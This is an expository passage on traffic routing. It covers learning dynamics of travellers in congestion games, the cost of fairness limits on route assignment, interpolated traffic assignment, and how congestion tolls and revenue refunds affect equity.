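With equal learning rates, total travel time in the Braess network settled between the optimum and the equilibrium, and source disparity fluctuated around zero. With unequal rates, the total was similar, but the slower-learning group had longer trips, and this gap lasted until the end of the simulation. It was at most about 0.1 time units on trips of 1.5 to 2, or roughly 5%.

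The reason faster learners gain here is not obvious. When everyone uses the extra link, all three routes have a travel time of 2, so a faster learner has no better route to find.

An earlier experiment by Michailidis and colleagues (2025) suggests an explanation. They gave everyone the same learning rate but let one group explore more. The largest gap, 0.104, arose when one group always chose at random and the other did so on a fifth of its trips. A short calculation gives nearly the same gap if we assume that everyone uses the extra link except when a random choice sends them elsewhere. A third of the fully random group then avoids its narrow first road, so that road takes 0.67 instead of 1. The other group's first road still takes 0.93. The average trip takes 1.64 for the fully random group and 1.75 for the other, a difference of 0.107.

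The exploring group gains because its members reduce congestion on a road that only their group uses. But each traveller loses time by exploring, since the group's route over the link takes 1.47 and its other two routes take 1.67 and 1.80. Faster learners may benefit their group in the same way, if they abandon the link more readily after a slow trip.

In the 2025 experiments, travel times also differed between groups that explored equally. The free link from the first origin to the second makes no difference at equilibrium, but with it in place, explorers from the first origin sometimes crowded the second group's first road, so travellers from the second origin had longer trips. The gap shrank when everyone explored on more than half of their trips.

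### The Amsterdam metro

In the metro before 2018 (phase A), the price of learning rose well above 1 and then fell back to 1, whether or not the groups learned at the same rate. Michailidis and colleagues report that faster learners had an advantage until it fell back. Travellers from West had only one route, so their learning rate had no effect. The experiment therefore varied only how fast travellers from East learned to avoid the detour through South. When travellers from East choose at random, their trips average 45.3 minutes instead of 35, and the extra crowding lengthens trips from West from 62 minutes to 64.8. The disparity is then 19.5 minutes instead of 27, because the group with the shorter trip loses more time.

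With the North–South line (phase B), the price of learning again returned to 1 at every ratio. But when East learned faster, travellers from West ended up with longer travel times than at either the equilibrium or the optimum. Even when both groups learned at the same rate, the disparity kept oscillating.

Such shifts are possible even when the total travel time is nearly efficient. The table shows what happens in phase B if some of the hundred travellers from East take the new line through South instead of their usual route through Amstel.

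| From East through South | Average from West (minutes) | Average from East (minutes) | Source disparity | Total ÷ optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equilibrium) | 43.5 | 30.0 | 13.5 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 44.1 | 29.5 | 14.6 | 1.002 |
| 20 | 44.7 | 29.5 | 15.2 | 1.010 |
| 30 | 45.3 | 30.0 | 15.3 | 1.025 |

With ten travellers on the new line, the total is only 0.2% above the optimum, but the disparity is more than a minute higher. As in the Braess network, the group that spreads out gains on average, although those who take the slower route lose. Travellers could stay on the slower route if their estimate of the other one is outdated and they have almost stopped exploring.

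With the hypothetical West–Amstel line (phase C), the price of learning stayed above 1 for some ratios, and the disparity did not always reach its equilibrium value. Michailidis and colleagues conclude that unequal learning can prevent the system from reaching equilibrium. The disparity is better evidence for this than the total travel time, because the equilibrium in phase C is itself about 0.8% above the optimum, so the price of learning would settle at about 1.008 even if learning succeeded.

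The slow approach to equilibrium may matter more than the final state. At the most unequal ratios, the price of learning stayed well above 1 for thousands of trips. If each step is a working day, 2,000 steps take about eight years, and a city may well change its network again in that time.

### How much of the inequality comes from learning?

Michailidis and colleagues conclude that a low price of anarchy does not guarantee equitable outcomes. This is correct, but learning is not needed to show it, because the equilibrium in phase A has a price of anarchy of 1 and a disparity of 27 minutes.

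In phase B, travellers from West would need 9 minutes more even on empty trains, and crowding adds 4.5 minutes at equilibrium, for a total gap of 13.5 minutes. In the simulations with unequal learning rates, the gap mostly stayed between about 12 and 16 minutes. Unequal learning therefore usually added no more than about 2.5 minutes, and in some cases the gap was smaller than at equilibrium.

The Braess results are not a direct test of the conclusion, because the price of anarchy there is 1.33, which is not low. They do support the related claim that two populations can have nearly the same price of learning even when only one of them has equal travel times across its groups.

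### Is it better to learn fast?

A high learning rate is not always an advantage. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulated 100 travellers in Braess's original network, with one origin and the extra link open. Everyone explored on 1% of trips, and this rate never fell.

When all travellers had the same learning rate, average travel time was lowest with rates between 0.6 and 0.8. At these rates, traffic moved in cycles. Average travel time dropped suddenly from near the equilibrium towards the optimum, then gradually rose again as people returned to the link. The cycles continue because travellers learn only about the route they have just taken, so they notice late that another route has become faster.

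If everyone else learned at a rate of 0.6, a single traveller did best with a rate of about 0.01. Fast learners change routes often, so the travel time on one trip does not predict the next one well, and a slow learner does better by averaging over many trips. If everyone else learned at a rate below 0.05, a high rate such as 0.5 was better, because traffic then changed gradually and a fast learner could follow it. Whatever rate everyone shared, a single traveller could do better by switching to a different one.

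The unequal rates that Michailidis and colleagues tested were all above 0.05, a range in which a single traveller in the one-origin network would have gained by learning more slowly. The two results are compatible because one concerns a single traveller and the other a whole group with its own road. Together they suggest that the advantage of fast learners depends on the network and on what other travellers do.

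Exploration has similarly mixed effects. *Counter-Intuitive Effects of Q-Learning Exploration in a Congestion Dilemma* (Carissimo, 2024) found that the population as a whole did best when people chose randomly on about 1% of trips, but in the later experiments an individual gained by exploring more than that. Michailidis and colleagues (2025) found that inefficiency rose until people explored on about a tenth of their trips, then fell as they explored more. Exploration can also stabilise learning. *The impact of exploration on convergence and performance of multi-agent Q-learning dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Paccagnan) proved that it brings a smooth version of Q-learning close to an equilibrium in network games, a different class of models in which participants interact with their neighbours.

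### Learning speed, income and information

Michailidis and colleagues use the learning rate to represent unequal access to resources and information. They cite research showing that residents of low-income neighbourhoods explore their cities less, and that people from wealthier backgrounds tolerate more risk and uncertainty. But in the 2026 experiments, all travellers had the same exploration rate and differed only in how much weight they gave their latest trip. The 2025 experiments fit this evidence better because they varied exploration.

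The learning rate is also a doubtful measure of how well informed a traveller is. A commuter with a high learning rate reacts more strongly to the last trip but knows no more than anyone else, whereas one with a good travel app knows how long several routes take today, including those they did not use. Carissimo and colleagues modelled information separately, by letting travellers also update their estimates for routes they had not taken. Each individual gained from using this feedback, but when everyone used it, the cycles faded and average travel time rose towards that of the inefficient equilibrium.

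This complicates Michailidis and colleagues' advice that planners help slower groups with targeted communication, real-time travel information or a gradual introduction of new lines. In the Amsterdam model the equilibrium is almost efficient, so helping everyone reach it sooner should save time overall. In Braess's network, the same information could make the groups' travel times more equal but lengthen the average trip.

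### Learners who never settle

Even people who all learn in the same way may never reach an equilibrium. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied two parallel roads whose travel times are proportional to their traffic, so the price of anarchy is 1. Each day, all travellers choose a road with the same probabilities. They then lower the probability of the slower road and raise that of the faster one, by more if the times differ more. If a share x used the first road today, tomorrow's share is

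x ÷ (x + (1 − x)·e^(a(x − b))),

where b is the share at equilibrium. The number a is larger when there is more traffic or when travellers react more strongly.

The shares approach the equilibrium if a is small, but not if a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), because then so many people leave the crowded road at once that the other one becomes crowded. For two identical roads, b is 1/2 and the limit is 8. Above that limit, traffic swings back and forth from day to day.

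| a | Share on the first road, on alternate days | Total ÷ optimum | Slower road's time ÷ faster road's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 9 | 22%, 78% | 1.30 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 14%, 86% | 1.50 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 0.7%, 99.3% | 1.97 | 138 |

As a grows, the total approaches twice the optimum, the worst possible value for these roads. If the roads differ, enough traffic makes the pattern chaotic, and from some starting points it never settles into a regular cycle. Yet Chotibut and colleagues proved that each road's share of traffic, averaged over many days, equals its equilibrium share, so a planner could not detect the problem from average traffic alone.

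Learning more slowly lowers a, but more traffic raises it again. Even if people react less and less as they gain experience, the chaos can continue indefinitely if the number of travellers keeps growing fast enough. Chotibut and colleagues argue that in a large city, such slowing learning could take impractically long to produce the efficient results that the theory predicts.

On any one day, these swings are very unfair to people making the same trip. With a = 10, most travellers take almost six times as long as the rest. Over many days the unfairness evens out, because everyone has the same chance of choosing the faster road. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) notes that complex behaviour of this kind persists when travellers have different learning rates. Travellers then no longer have the same probability of choosing each road, and those who adapt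 at one speed could be on the crowded road more often than the others.

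## How much total travel time must be given up to keep routes fair?

A coordinator does not have to choose between a fair equilibrium and an efficient optimum. The coordinator can also set a limit on unfairness and look for the lowest total among the routings that respect it. Such a routing is a constrained optimum, and

price of fairness = total travel time at the constrained optimum ÷ total travel time at the optimum.

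A price of 1.05 means that the limit adds 5% to total travel time. *Reconciling Selfish Routing with Social Good* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research on dividing resources, where the same term means the proportion of the total benefit that is lost when the division is fair.

The equilibrium satisfies any limit on loaded or average unfairness, since both equal 1 there. A coordinator can therefore always choose the equilibrium, so the price of fairness for such limits never exceeds the price of anarchy. In a city where the price of anarchy is 1.03, giving everyone who makes the same trip the same travel time adds at most 3% to the lowest possible total travel time.

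### The cost on two roads

On Pigou's roads, loaded unfairness is 1/x when a share x of the traffic takes the short road, so limiting loaded unfairness sets a minimum for x.

| Limit on loaded unfairness | Share on the short road | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.750 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 0.778 | 1.04 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 0.840 | 1.12 |
| 1.1 | 91% | 0.917 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.33 |

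Lowering the limit from 2 to 1.5 adds less than 4% to total travel time, because the total barely changes near its minimum. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1 adds almost eight times as much.

Su and colleagues give an example where a limit rules out every compromise. The long road now always takes 1 + β hours, where β is between 0 and 1, and the limit on loaded unfairness is also 1 + β. If anyone takes the long road, the short road takes less than an hour, so the ratio of the two times exceeds the limit. Everyone must therefore take the short road, for a total travel time of 1. At the optimum, a share (1 + β)/2 takes the short road, and the total is (3 + 2β − β²)/4. With β = 0.5 this is 0.9375, so the price of fairness is about 1.07.

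A limit on average unfairness lets the coordinator reduce total travel time. When the first few drivers move to the long road, loaded unfairness jumps from 1 to just over 1 + β, but average unfairness rises only slightly above 1 because so few drivers have the slow trip. The coordinator can keep moving drivers until average unfairness reaches the limit or total travel time stops falling.

| Limit, and hours on the long road | Total with limit on loaded unfairness | Total with limit on average unfairness | Optimum |
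|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.845 | 0.798 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.864 | 0.859 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.938 |

Su and colleagues proved that a limit on average unfairness never leads to a higher total travel time than the same limit on loaded unfairness. This is because average unfairness never exceeds loaded unfairness, so any routing that meets the loaded limit also meets the average one. But the average limit can protect travellers less. In the last row, an average limit of 1.5 lets the coordinator send a quarter of the travellers on a trip twice as long as everyone else's. A coordinator who finds that acceptable could set the loaded limit at 2 and get the same routing.

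### Choosing acceptable routes in advance

Finding the best routing under a limit on loaded unfairness is difficult in a large network. The usual methods improve a routing by mixing it with a better one, so they work only if any mixture of two acceptable routings is also acceptable. This condition fails even with two roads. If the long road takes 1.5 hours and the limit is 1.5, the coordinator may put everyone on the short road or everyone on the long road, but may not use both. Basu and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard. Even if a planner knows the optimum's traffic on every road, it is NP-hard to decide whether that traffic can be divided into routes that respect the limit.

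Jahn and colleagues avoided this difficulty by limiting normal length, a length that the planner gives each road in advance. With a tolerance of 2%, a route is acceptable if its normal length is at most 2% above the shortest for the same trip. The acceptable routes stay the same however the traffic moves, so mixtures cause no trouble. Their algorithm starts from any acceptable routing and repeats three steps:

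1. Calculate the marginal cost of every road at the current traffic.
2. For each origin-destination pair, find the acceptable route with the lowest marginal cost.
3. Shift traffic towards these routes, choosing the amount that lowers the total most.

The program stops when total travel time is provably within 0.5% of the lowest possible. The second step is NP-hard, because a route has to be short and also add little to total travel time. The program works outwards from the origin and keeps, at each junction, every partial route that no other beats on both counts. This is fast enough in practice. Stier-Moses, who developed the method with Jahn and colleagues, tested it on a map of Berlin with 12,100 junctions and 49,689 origin-destination pairs. With a tolerance of 2%, a run took 21 minutes on an ordinary 2004 computer, compared with 92 minutes for the unrestricted optimum.

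The results depend heavily on the choice of normal length, and travel times on empty roads are a poor choice. With them, tolerances below 40% produced a higher total travel time than selfish routing in Neukölln, a district of Berlin. One of Stier-Moses's examples shows how this can happen. Three roads connect two towns and take 1.01, 1 + x and 1 + x² hours. With a tolerance of zero, the 1.01-hour road is unacceptable because it is 1% slower than the others when they are empty. All traffic must use the other two, where trips take 1.45 and 1.30 hours. With a tolerance of 1%, nearly everyone takes the 1.01-hour road and no trip is longer than that. The stricter limit raises the total by 36% and makes travel times less equal.

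Stier-Moses therefore recommends using equilibrium travel times as normal lengths. Every route used at equilibrium is then acceptable, so the constrained optimum cannot have a higher total travel time than selfish routing. The table shows his results for a tolerance of 2%. The last two columns leave out the worst-off 1% of drivers.

| Network | Equilibrium total above optimum | Constrained total above optimum | Loaded unfairness, constrained | Loaded unfairness, optimum |
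|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 3.5% | 0.8% | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Friedrichshain | 15.4% | 5.1% | 1.65 | 2.06 |
| Winnipeg | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| Neukölln | 9.4% | 3.0% | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| Three Berlin districts | 6.9% | 2.1% | 1.29 | 1.47 |
| Chicago (simplified) | 2.2% | 0.4% | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Berlin | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.21 | 1.44 |

The constrained optimum achieved 61% to 94% of the saving in total travel time that the unconstrained optimum offers over selfish routing. In Neukölln, 4.5% of drivers under the constrained optimum took over 10% longer than the fastest driver on the same trip, compared with 15.3% under the unconstrained optimum. Only 0.3% took over 10% longer than they would at equilibrium, compared with 4.6% under the unconstrained optimum.

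However, a tolerance of 2% did not keep actual travel times within 2% of each other. In Friedrichshain, travel times differed by up to 65%, because the roads that drivers left became faster and the roads they joined became slower. Part of the measured inequality is calculation error, because even the computed equilibria show differences of 4% to 6%, where an exact equilibrium would show none.

### What these limits guarantee

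In theoretical work with Andreas Schulz, Stier-Moses explained why times on empty roads are a poor choice. If travel times are linear and the tolerance is φ − 1, then

total at the constrained optimum ≥ (2 − φ) · total at equilibrium.

A tolerance of 5% can save at most 5% compared with selfish routing. To prove this, note that a linear road with travel time ax + b has marginal cost 2ax + b, which is twice its travel time minus b, its time when empty. Total travel time is a convex function of traffic, so moving away from the equilibrium changes the total by at least the amount calculated with marginal costs held at their equilibrium values. That amount is twice the change in travel time calculated at equilibrium times, minus the change in time on empty roads. The first term cannot be negative because everyone was already on a fastest route. No acceptable route is more than φ times as long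 as the shortest on empty roads, so the change in time on empty roads is at most φ − 1 times everyone's total shortest time on empty roads. The saving is therefore at most φ − 1 times the equilibrium total, or 5% of it when φ = 1.05. A version of Braess's network saves 2.3% with this tolerance, so the largest possible saving is between 2.3% and 5%.

If equilibrium times are used as normal lengths, the saving can be as large as the price of anarchy allows, even with a tolerance of zero. On Pigou's roads, both routes take an hour at equilibrium, so both are acceptable and the constrained optimum is the same as the unconstrained one. It saves 25%, but half the travellers take twice as long as the others. So a tolerance of zero can still leave loaded unfairness at its worst possible value for linear roads. The only general guarantee is that loaded unfairness is at most the steepness γ, which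 holds even when routes are not restricted. The lower unfairness in Berlin and the other networks is an empirical result.

Later researchers tried to limit actual travel times. According to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment*, Enrico Angelelli, Valentina Morandi and colleagues first used linear programs to approximate the problem with normal lengths. In 2020, Angelelli, Morandi and Maria Grazia Speranza formulated two models with limits that depend on traffic and replaced the curved travel-time functions with linear approximations. An accurate approximation requires a very large program with whole-number variables that takes a long time to solve.

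### Interpolated traffic assignment

Devansh Jalota, Kiril Solovey and colleagues, who wrote *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, proposed a much faster method, interpolated traffic assignment. It minimises a blend of total travel time, which is lowest at the optimum, and the sum of the areas under the roads' travel-time curves, which is lowest at equilibrium:

α · (total travel time) + (1 − α) · (sum of areas),

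where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the result is the equilibrium, and with α = 1 it is the optimum.

For any α, the resulting routing is what selfish travellers would choose if each road took t(x) + α·x·t′(x) instead of t(x). They would then count a share α of the delay they cause others. Any program that computes equilibria can therefore find this routing without checking which routes are acceptable. On Pigou's roads, a given α produces the same routing as a limit of 1 + α in the first table.

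Jalota and colleagues proved that the total is never higher than at equilibrium. If it were, the equilibrium would have a lower total as well as the lowest sum of areas, and so a lower blend, which is impossible. They also proved that

total ÷ optimal total ≤ 1 + ((1 − α)/α) · (A − B)/O,

where A and B are the sums of areas at the optimum and at equilibrium, and O is the optimal total. This follows from comparing the blend with its value at the optimum. For Pigou's roads, A is 0.625, B is 0.5 and O is 0.75. With α = 0.5, the bound is 1.17, while the actual ratio is 1.04.

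If travel times are polynomials of degree at most m, loaded unfairness is at most 1 + αm, however the coordinator divides the traffic on each road into routes. The proof is the same as for the optimum, except that it replaces marginal cost with t(x) + α·x·t′(x), which is at most 1 + αm times the travel time. For the planners' usual curve, where m is 4, the coordinator can guarantee a limit of 1.5 by setting α to 0.125.

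In tests, unfairness was far below this bound, so the formula is overly cautious. Jalota and colleagues instead try values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, measure the unfairness of each result, and keep the one with the lowest total travel time within the unfairness limit. They proved that the right α gives the constrained optimum on two parallel roads, but they have no such proof for larger networks.

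As α increases, traffic and total travel time change gradually, but unfairness can jump when a new route comes into use. If Pigou's long road takes 1.5 hours, nobody uses it until α exceeds 0.5. Loaded unfairness then goes from 1 to just over 1.5, although only a few drivers have moved.

### Speed and trade-offs on street maps

Jalota and colleagues tested the method on six networks: Sioux Falls, Anaheim, eastern Massachusetts and the Berlin districts of Friedrichshain, Tiergarten and Prenzlauer Berg. One value of α took 0.03 to 0.33 seconds to run, so trying all 101 values would take about half a minute on the slowest network. Their implementation of Jahn and colleagues' method took 18 to 74 seconds for one tolerance, roughly 90 to 670 times as long. They concede that a more specialised search for acceptable routes would reduce the difference.

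Interpolation also produced a lower total travel time than the older method at most levels of unfairness. The older method did better only in Sioux Falls and Prenzlauer Berg, and only when the limit was loose. At strict limits, its total was sometimes well above the equilibrium total. That should not happen when equilibrium times serve as normal lengths, so the version tested probably used distances or empty-road times instead. Stier-Moses had already found empty-road times inferior. The results could be much closer with the version he recommended.

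Jalota and colleagues report that interpolation can halve unfairness while adding at most 2% to total travel time. Whether 2% is a small increase depends on the network. Removing all inequality between people making the same trip would add 3.5% in Sioux Falls but 15% in Friedrichshain, according to Stier-Moses's figures.

A simpler alternative is to compute the equilibrium and the optimum and mix the two routings. This method needs only two computations, but it performed worse because it can use only routes that appear in the equilibrium or the optimum. Blending the sums can bring other routes into use.

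Su and colleagues used interpolation to compare limits on loaded and average unfairness in Anaheim, Sioux Falls, Massachusetts and Friedrichshain. They computed a routing for each α in steps of 0.01 and measured both kinds of unfairness. For the same limit, using the average measure gave a lower total travel time in every case except one point in Friedrichshain. Since they applied both limits to the same list of routings, the average limit could never have given a higher total. The tests show that the difference matters on realistic networks, but not which limit travellers would find fairer.

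### Prices that support the routing

Drivers on the slower routes would save time by switching, so the coordinator needs a way to keep them there. If everyone values time equally, a toll of α·x·t′(x) on each road is enough, with x set to the planned traffic. On Pigou's roads with α = 0.5, two thirds of the drivers take the short road, which takes 40 minutes. The toll there is worth another 20 minutes, which makes the short road equivalent to the hour-long one, so nobody gains by switching.

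If drivers value time differently, the same toll is worth more minutes to some than to others, and this formula no longer works. Jalota and colleagues instead find the tolls with a linear program, which assigns drivers to routes in the way that minimizes the total value of their travel time without exceeding the planned traffic on any road. The toll on a road is the amount by which this total would fall if the road could carry slightly more traffic.

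Such tolls exist only if the cheapest assignment fills every road exactly to its planned level, which it always does for interpolated routings. If it left room on some road, everybody could travel with less traffic there and no more anywhere else. That would lower the blended sum, which the interpolated routing already minimizes.

### Fast routes left empty

Loaded and average unfairness compare only routes in use, so a coordinator can respect a limit by keeping everyone off a fast route. Su and colleagues give an example in Braess's network with the extra link open and three quarters of a unit of traffic. At the optimum, a third of the travellers cross the link and need 1 hour, while the others need 1.5. With a limit of 1.05 on either measure, the coordinator's best option is to leave the link empty. Everyone then needs 1.375 hours, and total travel time is 3% above the optimum. That is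 still faster for everyone than the 1.5 hours at equilibrium, but a driver who disobeyed and crossed the link would need only 0.75 hours.

Such a limit does not by itself prevent waste either. If Pigou's long road took 10 hours, sending everyone down it would give them equal travel times, even though everyone could arrive within an hour by the other road. Basu and colleagues point out that the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large for routings that are fair in this sense.

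They also study a stricter rule, under which nobody may take more than θ times as long as the fastest available route, whether or not anyone uses it. This does limit waste. In the proof of the 4/3 bound for linear roads, the equilibrium total is at most the total of any other routing at frozen times. Under the stricter rule it is at most θ times that total, and the same algebra gives

total ≤ (4θ/(4 − θ)) · optimal total

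for θ below 4. With θ = 1.1, even the worst such routing is at most 52% above the optimum.

The stricter rule can make travel times less equal. With a full unit of traffic in Braess's network, everyone takes 1.5 hours at the optimum, but the route over the empty link would take only 1 hour, so the optimum breaks the rule if θ is 1.25. The coordinator has to send a third of the drivers over the link to comply. Those drivers then take 1.33 hours while the others take 1.67, and total travel time rises by 3.7%. A limit on loaded unfairness would not have increased total travel time here.

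The stricter rule makes sense if drivers know the alternatives and will take them. Basu and colleagues argue that people who rely on a navigation app often know only the routes it recommends, so they may compare themselves only with others who followed its advice.

### Gaps between different trips

All these limits apply within each origin-destination pair, so a routing can meet them while making one group's trips longer to shorten another's. In the network where a quarter of the travellers start at A and the rest at B, loaded unfairness at the optimum is 1, so even the strictest limit changes nothing and the price of fairness is 1. Yet at the optimum, trips from A take 50% longer than at equilibrium, while trips from B take 25% less time.

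A limit on unfairness within pairs sometimes happens to help another group, but not reliably. In the example of the city and the small village with δ = 0.1, the villagers' trip takes three times as long at the optimum as at equilibrium. Limiting loaded unfairness to 1.5 lowers the share of city traffic sent through the village from 20% to 16%. This treats city residents more equally, but the villagers' trip still takes 2.6 times as long as at equilibrium.

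*Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* reports that, in simulations of Barcelona, 17% of origin-destination pairs had a longer average travel time at the optimum than at equilibrium. The paper proposes also requiring that no pair's average exceed its equilibrium time, but leaves open how to compute the best routing under that constraint. The constraint is not convex, because a pair's average is calculated by multiplying its own route choices by travel times that depend on everyone's traffic. The paper suggests, as an alternative, that groups who gain could compensate those who lose.

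Keeping every origin-destination pair's average travel time at or below its equilibrium level can eliminate the whole saving in total travel time. In the network with origins A and B, sending anyone from A down the direct road raises A's average above its equilibrium time, so only the equilibrium satisfies the limit, and the price of fairness rises from 1 to 1.07. The limit also allows existing inequalities to remain, because it compares each group's time only with that group's own time at equilibrium. In the example of the hills and the coast, the equilibrium satisfies the limit even though one group travels for 3.5 hours and the other for 1.5.

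## Do tolls make efficient routing fair?

With the right tolls, the optimal routing is also an equilibrium. People making the same trip can then have the same total cost, counting both time and tolls, even though their travel times differ. Whether this is fair depends on how much an hour is worth to each traveller and on who gets the toll revenue.

### Marginal-cost tolls

The standard toll charges each driver for the delay they cause others, x·t′(x), where x is the road's traffic at the optimum. If everyone values time equally, we can express tolls in hours. Travel time plus toll on each road then equals the road's marginal cost, so selfish drivers produce the optimum.

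On Pigou's roads, the toll on the short road is worth 1/2 hour. Half the travellers spend 1/2 hour on that road and pay the equivalent of another 1/2 hour, while the others travel for 1 hour and pay nothing. Everyone's combined cost of time and toll is 1 hour, the same as without tolls. Total travel time falls by 1/4, but the toll revenue is 1/2·1/2 = 1/4, so the toll collector receives the whole saving. If the collector shares the revenue equally among all travellers, each one's combined cost falls to 3/4 hour.

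Without a refund, tolls can also make everyone much worse off. When the long road takes 1.8 hours, the 90% on the short road travel for 0.9 hours and pay a toll of 0.9, while the other 10% travel for 1.8 hours. Everyone's total cost, counting time and toll, is 1.8, compared with 1 before the toll. An equal refund of 0.81 lowers it to 0.99.

Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, proved that with linear travel-time functions and one origin-destination pair, marginal-cost tolls never reduce travellers' total cost, counting both time and tolls, unless the tolls are refunded. On a road with travel time ax + b, time plus toll is 2ax + b, so tolled travellers choose routes as if congestion caused twice the delay. With half the traffic, each tolled traveller would bear the same cost as a traveller bears with full traffic and no tolls. Adding the other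 half cannot lower this cost, so the cost with tolls is at least as high as without them.

Other tolls can help everyone even if the collector keeps the money. In Braess's network with the extra link, marginal-cost tolls of 1/2 on the two narrow roads shorten each trip from 2 hours to 1.5, but everyone pays the equivalent of half an hour. A toll of 1/2 on the link alone also shortens each trip to 1.5 hours, and nobody pays it because nobody uses the link, just as if it were closed. Cole and colleagues proved that with linear functions, no tolls can reduce the combined cost of time and tolls by more than closing the right roads would.

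### Who takes the slow road

If travellers value time differently, a toll sends those who value it least to the long road. Suppose the value of an hour is spread evenly from $0 to $40, and the long road again takes 1.8 hours. The coordinator wants a tenth of the travellers on it. At the optimum the short road saves 0.9 hours, which is worth $3.60 to someone who values an hour at $4. A $3.60 toll on the short road therefore sends the tenth of travellers who value time least to the long road.

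| Value of an hour | Hours with the toll | Toll paid | Gain without a refund | Gain with an equal refund of $3.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1.8 | – | −$1.60 | $1.64 |
| $4 | 0.9 or 1.8 | $3.60 or – | −$3.20 | $0.04 |
| $20 | 0.9 | $3.60 | −$1.60 | $1.64 |
| $40 | 0.9 | $3.60 | $0.40 | $3.64 |

Without a refund, only people who value an hour at more than $36 gain. With an equal refund everyone gains, although people near the $4 threshold gain almost nothing.

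The value of time usually rises with income, so tolls will mostly put poor people on the slow road. Without tolls, the coordinator could have chosen who took it by lottery or rotated people from day to day. A defender of tolls can point out that the people on the slow road are now those who would pay least to avoid it. The money value of the time spent travelling falls by 9%, from $20 to $18.18 per traveller, although total hours fall by only 1%. But the 9% figure gives a rich person's hour more weight than a poor person's, and someone who thinks all hours should count equally would count the gain as only 1%.

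Tolls can produce the optimum even when travellers value time differently. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing*, proved that with one origin-destination pair, suitable tolls always exist if every traveller is at least slightly sensitive to money. Their general proof does not show how to find the tolls, but they give an efficient method for a finite number of traveller types and convex travel-time functions. This method can also pick the tolls that cost travellers least. They left open whether such tolls exist for several pairs. For the usual travel-time functions they do, because the optimum is one of the routings covered by the linear program that finds prices for interpolated traffic assignment.

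The tolls can be very expensive, however. Cole and colleagues found that the combined burden of travel time and tolls is guaranteed to stay within a fixed multiple of the burden of travel time alone, whatever the network, only if some people are extremely sensitive to money. Small tolls are then enough to make those people change their routes. Most populations don't meet this condition, including one where everyone values time equally.

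### Tolls and income inequality

Gemici, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2018), in *Wealth Inequality and the Price of Anarchy*, studied what tolls do to the distribution of income. In their main model, a person with income q who takes a trip of t hours and pays a toll τ bears a cost of

q·t + τ.

An hour of travel costs each person the same fraction of their income. A person with income q who travels for time t and pays a toll τ has q − α·(q·t + τ) left after the trip, where the small number α represents how much travel matters to their finances.

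Their "Iniquity Theorem" covers networks where everyone makes the same trip. Without tolls, everyone travels equally long and loses the same fraction of income, so the Gini index of incomes does not change. Tolls raise the index, except in special cases where it stays the same, such as when a toll on Braess's link deters even the richest. As a fraction of income, the cost of a trip is proportional to t + τ/q, where t is the travel time, τ the toll and q the traveler's income. A richer person can always take the same route as a poorer one, and the toll is then a smaller fraction of the richer person's income. At equilibrium the richer person's fractional cost is therefore never higher, so the trip works like a regressive tax.

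The theorem does not imply that poor people become poorer. Suppose the value of an hour is again spread evenly from $0 to $40, but the travellers use Pigou's original roads. A toll of $10 puts the richer half on the short road. The poorer half still travel for an hour and pay nothing, so they are no worse off. Someone who values an hour at $40 saves half an hour, worth $20, and gains $10 after the toll. Inequality rises only because the richer half gain.

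To measure the size of the effect, Gemici and colleagues define the iniquity index as the rate at which the Gini index rises with α, starting from α = 0. They calculate it for Pigou's roads with tolls that minimise total travel time. If the income of a person who is richer than a fraction y of the population is proportional to y^β, then

iniquity index = β(β + 1) ÷ ((β + 2)·2^(β+3)).

When β = 1, as in the example, the iniquity index is 1/24, or about 0.042. If an hour's travel costs a tenth of income, tolls raise the Gini index from 0.333 to about 0.338. The iniquity index is highest when β is about 1.7, which corresponds to a Gini index of 0.46, close to Singapore's in 2016 before taxes and transfers. Even then it is only 0.048, so tolls on these roads increase inequality only slightly.

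The result depends on everyone making the same trip. When only rich people use the tolled roads, tolls reduce inequality across the whole population, although they still increase it among the people who pay. Gemici and colleagues call their counterexamples contrived, but a charge for driving into an expensive business district could work similarly if most of the drivers are well off.

They also looked for the effect in Singapore, which has high road tolls, using sensor records of students' trips to school. They estimated wealth from property prices near each home and divided the students into nine wealth brackets. Students in the two poorest brackets took about 7 and 5 minutes longer than the others on average. Wealthier students travelled more by car, which is faster. These results are consistent with the theorem but are only weak evidence for it, since Singapore also makes cars very expensive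 to own, and the study doesn't compare travel times with and without tolls.

### Returning the revenue

The theorem assumes that no revenue goes back to travellers. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021), in *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes*, assume that all of it does. They proved that if tolls lower the total value of travel time, the collector can leave every group at least as well off as before and avoid increasing inequality. Each member of a group receives

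refund = cost with tolls − cost without tolls + an equal share of the total saving,

where both costs include time and the first also includes tolls. The first two terms restore everyone to their original position. The revenue covers them with the total saving left over, because tolls only move money from travellers to the collector.

In the 1.8-hour example, the total saving is $1.82 per traveller, so sharing it equally leaves everyone $1.82 better off. Someone who values an hour at $4 receives $5.02, and someone who values it at $40 receives $1.42. Adding the same amount to every income cannot increase inequality. The collector can instead give the saving to the poorest groups first, which produces the lowest Gini index possible without harming anyone.

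Refunds can also compensate for longer travel times when people make different trips. In the network where a quarter of the traffic starts at A and the rest at B, trips from A take 1.5 hours at the optimum and trips from B take 0.75. If everyone values time equally, the marginal-cost toll on the road from B is 0.75, and dividing the revenue equally gives each traveler a refund of 0.5625. Everyone's total cost is then 0.9375, compared with 1 at equilibrium.

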